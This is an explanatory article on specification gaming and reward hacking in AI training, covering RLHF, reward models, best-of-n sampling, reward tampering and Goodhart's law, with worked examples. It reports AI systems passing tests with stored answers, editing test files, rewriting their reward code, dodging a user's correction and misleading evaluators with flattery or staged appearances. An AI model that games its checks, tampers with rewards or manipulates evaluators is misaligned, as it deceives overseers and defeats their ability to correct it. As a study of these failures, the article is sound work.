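# How an AI Can Manipulate the Signals That Measure Its Success, and How Red-Teaming and Related Defences Work

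## How an AI system is scored, and where the score can come apart from the goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score without achieving the result its designers intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking. It can arise whenever developers train a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, as they do with most leading language models (programs that generate text, including computer code). The score stands in for something developers care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether a program will work for the person who asked for it.

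*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning the office, but it can earn just as much by closing its eyes, which breaks no written rule.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in some environment, and its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The true objective is what the designers want to happen. A value signal is any measurement or judgement that they use to score the agent, such as a sensor reading, a test result or a human rating. A proxy is the measured quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective. The grader is the program, trained model or person that assigns the score.

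Reward is the number the training algorithm receives. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is according to someone's preferences. An action can earn a high reward but lead to an outcome with low utility for the designers.

### From an action to a training update

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that sorts invoices by date. The true objective is code that works on the user's invoices, including next year's, and that a colleague could maintain. The assistant's developers have two value signals. A test program runs the function on ten lists of invoices and compares the output with the correct results. A human evaluator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

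The assistant acts by writing code and, if it works as an agent, by running commands and editing files. These actions change the world, which here means the contents of a project folder. The developers want the assistant to change the folder, since adding good code changes it. But the folder may hold the tests as well as the solution, so the assistant might change the tests too.

The test program then checks the result on ten of the endlessly many possible lists. A working function gets full marks, but so does one that recognises the ten lists and returns stored answers. An assistant with permission to edit the test file can also change what counts as passing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the typical exploits of AI agents. The human evaluator also depends on a measurement, the text on the screen, and can't tell from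 it whether code the assistant describes as tested was in fact tested.

The evaluator forms a judgement from that text. A confident tone, a longer explanation or agreement with the evaluator's own opinions can all sway it. Some errors arise even when the assistant does nothing to cause them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, an evaluator who believes heavily commented code is easier to maintain will choose it, and the assistant will learn to write comments whether or not they help.

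A program converts passed tests or the evaluator's pick into a number, and that program runs on a physical machine. Amodei and colleagues stress that even an abstract reward like the score in a board game must be stored in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with broad enough access could overwrite it. Developers can prevent much of this tampering by running the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the scoring machine.

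Finally, the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the assistant's parameters, the numbers in its neural network that determine what it writes. The assistant influences this step even if it never tampers with the algorithm, because the algorithm learns from answers the assistant produced. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) treats this as a structural weakness of learning from human feedback, because the model being trained supplies the answers that evaluators compare.

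*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects to find which of these links give an agent an incentive to tamper. An agent can gain reward by influencing a quantity, such as the contents of the test file, only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that quantity to the reward. If designers remove every such path, the incentive disappears, however capable the agent is. A path that remains shows that tampering could increase the reward, but doesn't establish that it does.

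Wang and colleagues put the mismatch between score and goal in symbols. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, they write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true objective and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy, and call the difference the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

A gap of the same size for every answer would do no harm, because the answers would still rank in the same order. Problems arise when the proxy changes the ranking. On the ten tests, the function with stored answers gets the same score as the working one, and that tie is a problem if stored answers are easier to produce.

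### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that turn scores into behaviour by trial and error. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

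The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes it makes the choices that led to reward more often, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

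For the coding assistant, the state is the user's request and the action is the whole answer, so in the simplest set-up an episode lasts one step and discounting has no effect. Suppose the assistant writes eight answers to the invoice request and three of them pass all ten tests. A common scheme gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five 0, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the three answers more probable and the other five less probable. If all eight had passed, or none had, a method that compares answers within the group would have had almost nothing to learn from.

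Opinions differ on how safe this kind of scoring is. Lambert writes that most developers who train on tests don't use a learned scorer, because models are robust to over-optimisation in such domains. Wang and colleagues object that a test rewards any final answer that passes, however the model reached it, which encourages guessing and made-up reasoning. Both can be right. A fixed program has no learned quirks for training to exploit, but it checks only what its author thought to check, so the function with stored answers can still pass.

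### Learning from human feedback

No test program can check whether an explanation is clear. For such qualities, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the score from people's choices. Lambert traces its modern form to 2017 experiments in which people picked the better of two clips of Atari gameplay. The method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT became the standard recipe for language models, and ChatGPT largely reused it. InstructGPT's developers first taught the model to answer questions, using roughly 10,000 examples. They then collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts to learn a score, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

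The learned score begins with two answers sampled from the assistant for the same request. An evaluator marks one as better, which makes it the chosen answer $y_c$ and the other the rejected answer $y_r$. The label records which answer won but, as Hahm and colleagues emphasise, not why. If the chosen answer had cleaner code and also opened with a compliment to the user, the label counts in favour of both.

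Developers then train a reward model, which predicts which output an evaluator would prefer. It is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

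Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the evaluator picks $y_1$. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

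This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and the proxy gap has no fixed size if it is read literally as a subtraction. Only the order of the scores and the distances between them can be right or wrong. The formula also treats each choice as a noisy reading of one stable scale. Lambert doubts that people choose this way, since an evaluator's preferences can shift over a long run of labelling.

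Reinforcement learning now runs as before, with the reward model's output as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward model to comparisons between answers but then use it to train the assistant, which may learn a poor policy as a result. This mismatch gets worse as training goes on, because the assistant's new answers look less and less like the ones that evaluators compared.

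Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets the price. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it here, one takes answers that the new policy writes, works out how many times likelier each is under the new policy than under the starting model, and averages the logarithms:

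$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. If every answer the new policy writes is ten times as likely as it used to be, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With $\beta = 0.2$, this lowers the policy's reward by 0.46 points.

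The penalty is heavy when the policy favours text that the starting model would almost never write, such as gibberish that scores well, but much lighter for bad behaviour the starting model already shows. Suppose one in a hundred of the starting model's answers returns stored outputs. A policy that always did this, and otherwise kept the original proportions, would have a KL divergence of only $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the general point that a well-aimed change can transform behaviour with little KL divergence. In their experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

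### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a grader without training the assistant further. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes $n$ answers, the grader scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The assistant's parameters don't change, so any difference in quality between $n = 4$ and $n = 400$ comes from selection alone. Changing $n$ is therefore a convenient way to vary optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a system's outputs have been selected for a high proxy score.

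Selection changes which answers users get, so it too has a KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues compute it as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4, about 6 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. The policy that always returns stored outputs, at 4.6 nats, is about as far from the starting model as the best of 270. Such comparisons say little about how hard each method has optimised. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who concluded that the measure is unsuitable for comparing the two.

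The formula can overshoot the exact divergence by any amount, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows using a model with just two possible outputs. If both outputs are equally likely at first, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound. The error is small for long answers, because the model seldom produces the same one twice.

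### Training on reward versus planning for reward

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search over policies for one that maximises expected reward. This describes the training process fairly, but the resulting policy need not represent reward or choose actions by predicting how much reward they will bring. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, goes further and argues that the trained agent will not come to value the reward signal as its main goal, because reward changes a network by reinforcing whatever computations came before it.

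Suppose two coding assistants have identical training records. One has learned habits, such as parsing dates, handling empty lists, and returning stored answers when the tests are visible. The other has a model of its grader and uses it before each answer to work out what would score highest. Both may return stored answers, so that behaviour alone does not show which assistant is which. They would be easier to tell apart in an unfamiliar setting, such as one with a command that raises the score directly and never came up in training. The first assistant has no habit that covers the command, but the second could work out that using it would raise its score.

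Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when this conflicts with what users or developers want. A language model has at least the background knowledge for this before reinforcement learning begins, because the text it was trained on includes discussions of tests, graders and rewards.

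## Three ways to score well without doing the task

An agent can exploit a gap in a measure that works as built, as when a coding assistant returns stored answers instead of computing them. It can tamper with the scoring process, for example by editing the test file. Or it can manipulate the evaluator, for example by claiming to have tested code it never ran. These methods need different fixes. More varied tests would expose the stored answers, but they wouldn't stop an assistant that can rewrite the tests, and locking the test file doesn't correct an evaluator's false belief.

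### Exploiting an intact measure

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

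The game counted every hit correctly, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that points would reflect progress in the race.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) put language models in a text-based grid version of a boat race without telling them the aim. GPT-5-mini got stuck in a loop, stepping on and off a single reward tile. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1. Because the loop scored poorly even on the proxy, it looks more like a failure to find the best policy than like specification gaming, which by definition scores well on the proxy.

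The flaw can also be in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to stand on boxes and surf them to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The seekers did find the hiders, so the score was accurate, but the designers had wanted strategies that a person might use. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed environments from flawed rewards, though they say that one of their hide-and-seek cases could fit either group. The agent doesn't tamper with the scoring in either group.

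### Tampering with the scoring process

Reward tampering alters the scoring process itself: its code, its parameters or the data it receives. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. At each time step the reward is

$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

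To make tampering possible, they replace the fixed signs with two parameters that the agent can reach:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\#\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either $+1$ or $-1$ and has its own tile in the grid. When the agent stands on that tile, the value flips. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The values start out reversed, so the program initially rewards rocks.

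Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. The agent's best result then depends on what it does about the parameters:

| What the agent does | $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ | $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ | What it brings in | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
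| Avoids the user and flips the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

Accepting the user's correction would cut the agent's best reward from 2 to 1, so the agent does better by avoiding the correction. Stepping once on the diamond parameter's tile raises the best reward to 3. An optimal standard agent, which maximises observed reward, therefore sets both parameters to $+1$ and collects both rocks and diamonds. Agents designed to maximise something else can behave differently in the same grid.

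Some researchers use the term wireheading for interference with the reward program or its output, and others use it for reward tampering in general. Everitt and colleagues compare it to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, who put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became so addicted to pressing the button that activated the electrodes that they forgot to eat and sleep. Avoiding the user is different, because the agent leaves the reward program alone but prevents its repair. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for interference with the way people train or update a reward function.

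The agent can also falsify the reward program's input without changing the program or its updates. In another version of the grid world, the program receives the agent's four-tile view and counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a certain tile adds a fake diamond that stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. After four visits, every visible tile appears to hold a diamond, so the agent can walk to the goal area and collect the highest possible reward without having moved a real diamond.

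Çağatan and Zhao found signs of the same behaviour in language models. They used a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and one spot makes all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward, but only 3.4 on a hidden measure of how well it had done the job.

An agent affects its own scoring all the time, so a definition of tampering has to exclude ordinary influence. In these examples, the agent changes the parameters when it visits the user and changes the camera's view whenever it turns. Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to what the designers intended. The designers state that the agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles, and the agent tampers with the reward function if it influences it by breaking either condition. It tampers with the input if it pushes the link between the world and the measurement outside its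 intended range, as it would by taping a diamond to the camera lens but not by turning the camera.

The link has to concern the facts that matter for the task, in this case where the diamonds are. Once a picture is taped to the camera, a diamond in the image no longer indicates a diamond in the goal area, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. In the boat race, a point still meant that the boat had hit a target, so the circling agent passes the test.

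Someone has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function and how much influence is acceptable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could detect tampering from a list of states, actions and rewards alone, since a parameter tile is just a tile until someone specifies that it stores part of the reward. In the *REALab* simulator (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), for example, the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and an agent can change its reward by pushing one of them.

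Language models have tampered with a reward program, though rarely and in a contrived setting. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to a version of its own training code. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although no task had trained it to do that. A model without the earlier training never tried in 100,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the finding concerning but cautions that such training conditions may not arise naturally. The experiment shows that tampering can develop from milder cheating, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models would tamper.

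### Manipulating the evaluator

Feedback manipulation raises the score by influencing what evaluators see, believe or prefer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. Its reward model learned from people's choices between short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

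The evaluators honestly reported what they thought they saw, and the software recorded their choices correctly, but they were mistaken about what was happening in the scene. Training could produce this mistake without the AI having any concept of an audience. If some early clips happened to look like a grasp, evaluators would have preferred them, and training would have made the hand positions in those clips more common.

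This case resembles the fake diamonds because both agents make an image misleading. The reward program in the diamond case had only the image, but a person interprets what is on the screen and can learn to interpret it better. Adding some lines to the scene was therefore enough to fix the problem, without changing the hand or the camera.

An agent can also change what evaluators want. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the user rates the assistant more highly. The user may have no false beliefs about the games.

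### Disagreement over terms

Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming a reward function from reward tampering, although later in the same paper they describe tampering with inputs as a form of gaming. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind treat specification gaming as the broader category and list reward tampering among the problems to solve within it. Anthropic likewise calls tampering a "more troubling form" of specification gaming, and compares it to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. Kumar and colleagues use "tampering" most broadly, to include influence on the user's preferences.

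"Reward hacking" has no settled meaning either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) ties the term to training and uses "specification gaming" for models' behaviour after deployment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies it to exploiting a learned reward or visible tests, manipulating the environment where code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes models that overwrite tests or delete checks from models whose outputs satisfy an intact checker but miss the point of the task.

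Because of this disagreement, two teams' rates of reward hacking can't be compared without knowing which behaviours each team counted. One team may count every case involving a stored answer, while another counts only cases where the AI edited the grader.

### When a proxy is hackable

Designers would also like to know in advance whether a proxy leaves room for gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal criterion. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average according to the true objective, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total according to the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

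$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

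Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning only the kitchen every time averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, so the worse behaviour gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or at least one gives all policies the same value. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions. So any useful proxy that simplifies the true objective by leaving out details that affect how policies rank can be hacked.

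The proof is short if policies can remember what happened earlier. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy $\pi^*$ is best on both measures and some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst on both. A mixture of the two chooses at random at the start, following $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises from worst to best on both measures. Any policy $\pi$ therefore scores the same as the mixture at some weight $\alpha$ on the true objective, and at some weight $\beta$ on the proxy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture with a weight halfway between them would score higher than $\pi$ on one measure and lower on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both measures rank policies identically. Policies without memory need a longer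 geometric argument.

The result holds even if we look only at nearly optimal policies. A finite list of policies does allow unhackable proxies that differ from the true objective, but a summary by one of the paper's authors, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, says this is unlikely to help in practice. Such proxies exist essentially because a slightly altered copy of the true reward can behave almost identically on a short list of policies.

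The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if training could exploit it, even if that is unlikely. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they describe their definition of hackability as arguably too strict.

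Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive as people do. But when they trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps stopped completely. The true reward, which penalises total commuting time, ended up about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

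This fits how designers choose proxies, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking then depends on which policy it is compared with. A coding assistant that returns stored answers to a few requests and improves on all the others would not count if it did better on average than the base policy. The boat in the lagoon did worse than a human racer, but it might have done no worse than a policy that steers at random and also never finishes.

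### Hard cases

Everitt and colleagues ask how the agent raised its score, while Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions depend only on the results. The two approaches usually agree, but they differ when an assistant deletes a failing test that was itself wrong.

Suppose one of the invoice tests mistakenly expects 3 February to come before 1 February. The assistant's function sorts correctly but fails that test, so the assistant deletes it and passes the rest. This would be part of the job if the developers had asked it to maintain the tests. If they had put the test file off limits, it is tampering by Everitt's criterion, even though the score now tracks the true objective better than before. Similarly, a grid-world agent that steps on both parameter tiles at the start, setting them to the values the user would have chosen, has still broken the conditions. Judged by the results, though, neither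 agent has gamed anything, because the user gets correct code in the first case and diamonds in the second.

The stricter verdict is worth keeping as well, because an assistant that deletes tests it considers wrong will sometimes delete a correct one, and the score will look the same either way. If the assistant reported the faulty test instead, the test would still get fixed, and the developers would make the decision.

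Honest persuasion is harder to classify, because evaluators are supposed to respond to good arguments. Suppose an evaluator thinks a correct answer is wrong, then raises the rating after the assistant points to the evidence. The rating is now more accurate, even though the assistant changed the evaluator's belief to get a better score, which sounds like manipulation. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, but applying that definition requires already knowing which influences are manipulative. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between satisfying preferences and shaping them, and imagine a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

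At least for factual questions, one can ask whether a technique would also have raised the rating of a wrong answer. Evidence that the evaluator can check mostly helps correct answers, while a confident tone helps correct and wrong answers alike, which makes ratings a less reliable measure of quality. Many real explanations contain both, and only experiments on misled raters can show how often people miss the difference.

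Whether flattery that the user enjoys counts as specification gaming depends on what the user wanted. In Anthropic's example, a model praises a user's poem while its private reasoning shows that it considers the poem bad. The praise is specification gaming if the user wanted criticism, but if the user wanted cheering up, the model arguably did what the user asked. The user's rating can't distinguish the two cases, because it reflects enjoyment in both.

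Even when flattery is clearly gaming, it can raise a rating in more than one way. A user who knows the poem is weak may still give a high rating because they enjoy compliments. The rating then accurately reflects the user's pleasure, and the assistant has exploited that. If the flattery instead convinces the user that the poem is good, the assistant has misled them, and the high rating rests on a false belief.

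## Goodhart's law: why optimising a proxy can destroy what it measured

Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use the measure to pursue that goal. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control.

A gap between the score and the goal matters little while developers use the score only to measure answers. If one answer in fifty is bad but scores well, the average score is still a good guide to average quality. Once developers keep only the top-scoring answers, or train on them, bad answers that score well become far more common.

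### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, several of which can operate at once.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose a reward model scores the coding assistant's answers, and each score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus random noise $Z$. The top scorer among a hundred answers is probably good, but it probably also had lucky noise, so its quality falls short of its score. If quality and noise are independent and follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues give the expected quality as

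$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When noise varies as much as quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. High-scoring answers therefore tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but a higher score still predicts a better answer, so selecting for high scores does no harm under this kind of noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect, known as regressional Goodhart, seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. These views are compatible, because discounting corrects the estimate of an answer's quality but doesn't reveal which high scores were due to luck.

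Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship fails. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained the reward model, it may score a ten-page explanation of a one-line sorting function above a short one. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. The reward model had learned too simple a rule. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes, as when wind gauges read too low above the speed they were built for. Similarly, the sorting method that runs fastest on ten invoices may be among the slowest on a million. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

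In causal Goodhart, the developers' intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Careful programmers tend to write both good code and many tests, so the number of tests predicts code quality. If the developers add a step that makes the assistant write twenty tests for every function, the number of tests goes up but the code stays the same, because care caused both and the new step doesn't make the assistant more careful. In a cruder example, a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering the records, without improving what the pupils have learned.

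Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, the coding assistant might favour a particular software library and know that reviewers overrate polished explanations. It could then polish only the answers that use the library, and reviewers who pick the best-looking answers would spread the library without meaning to. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the developers select on $M_R = G_R + X$, their goal plus an error, while the agent selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, its own goal multiplied by that error. Over all cases, $M_A$ may have no correlation with the agent's goal. Among the cases the developers then select, the correlation becomes positive because the agent has aligned their errors with its goal.

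Incentives can create the same problem. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, perhaps a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. An assistant that earns reward for each bug it fixes could likewise plant bugs to fix.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires an agent that knows or guesses what the developers will select for, because that agent chooses its actions to benefit from the selection. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant can be unaware that a grader exists, and the program that picks the winner only compares scores. The winner may still have scored well by chance or come from a region where the grader is unreliable. Causal failures come from what the developers do, so they don't need a second agent either. An assistant that returns stored answers purely from habit isn't adversarial in this sense, although one that predicts its grader and does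 the same thing may be.

### A three-output example

Suppose the assistant can give only three answers to the invoice request, and a reward model scores them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain and correct | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B: plain, with small faults | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C: polished, with a serious hidden bug | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

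The proxy seems accurate on ordinary answers. It ranks A above B, and its correlation with true quality is 0.88 across the assistant's normal output. Its only error is scoring a rare bad answer slightly higher than the best one.

Best-of-n returns C if at least one of the $n$ samples is C, and B only if every sample is B. In all other cases it returns A. The probabilities are therefore

$$P(C) = 1 - 0.98^n, \qquad P(B) = 0.49^n, \qquad P(A) = 0.98^n - 0.49^n.$$

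Multiplying each probability by the answer's quality and adding gives the mean true quality:

$$0.9\,P(A) + 0.6\,P(B) + 0.4\,P(C) = 0.4 + 0.5\cdot 0.98^n - 0.3\cdot 0.49^n.$$

For $n=4$, this is $0.4 + 0.5(0.9224) - 0.3(0.0576) = 0.844$.

| $n$ | $P(A)$ | $P(B)$ | $P(C)$ | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
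| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Going from one sample to four improves the answers by removing most of the B answers. After that, almost no B answers are left, and further sampling mainly raises the chance of finding C. The proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality begins to fall. By $n=100$, the user would be much better off with a single random answer.

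Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so C's lead of 0.02 does as much damage as a lead of 10 would. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the lead. Its ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.02$, the policy gives C about 10% of the time and averages 0.850, slightly better than best-of-n at its peak. At $\beta = 0.005$, C makes up 69% of answers and the average drops to 0.555. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) models RLHF with the same kind of exponential weighting and concludes that it improves welfare when the objective is stable and well aligned, but can amplify errors in a reward that is not.

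### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022 on models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human evaluators. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, optimised against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

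With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

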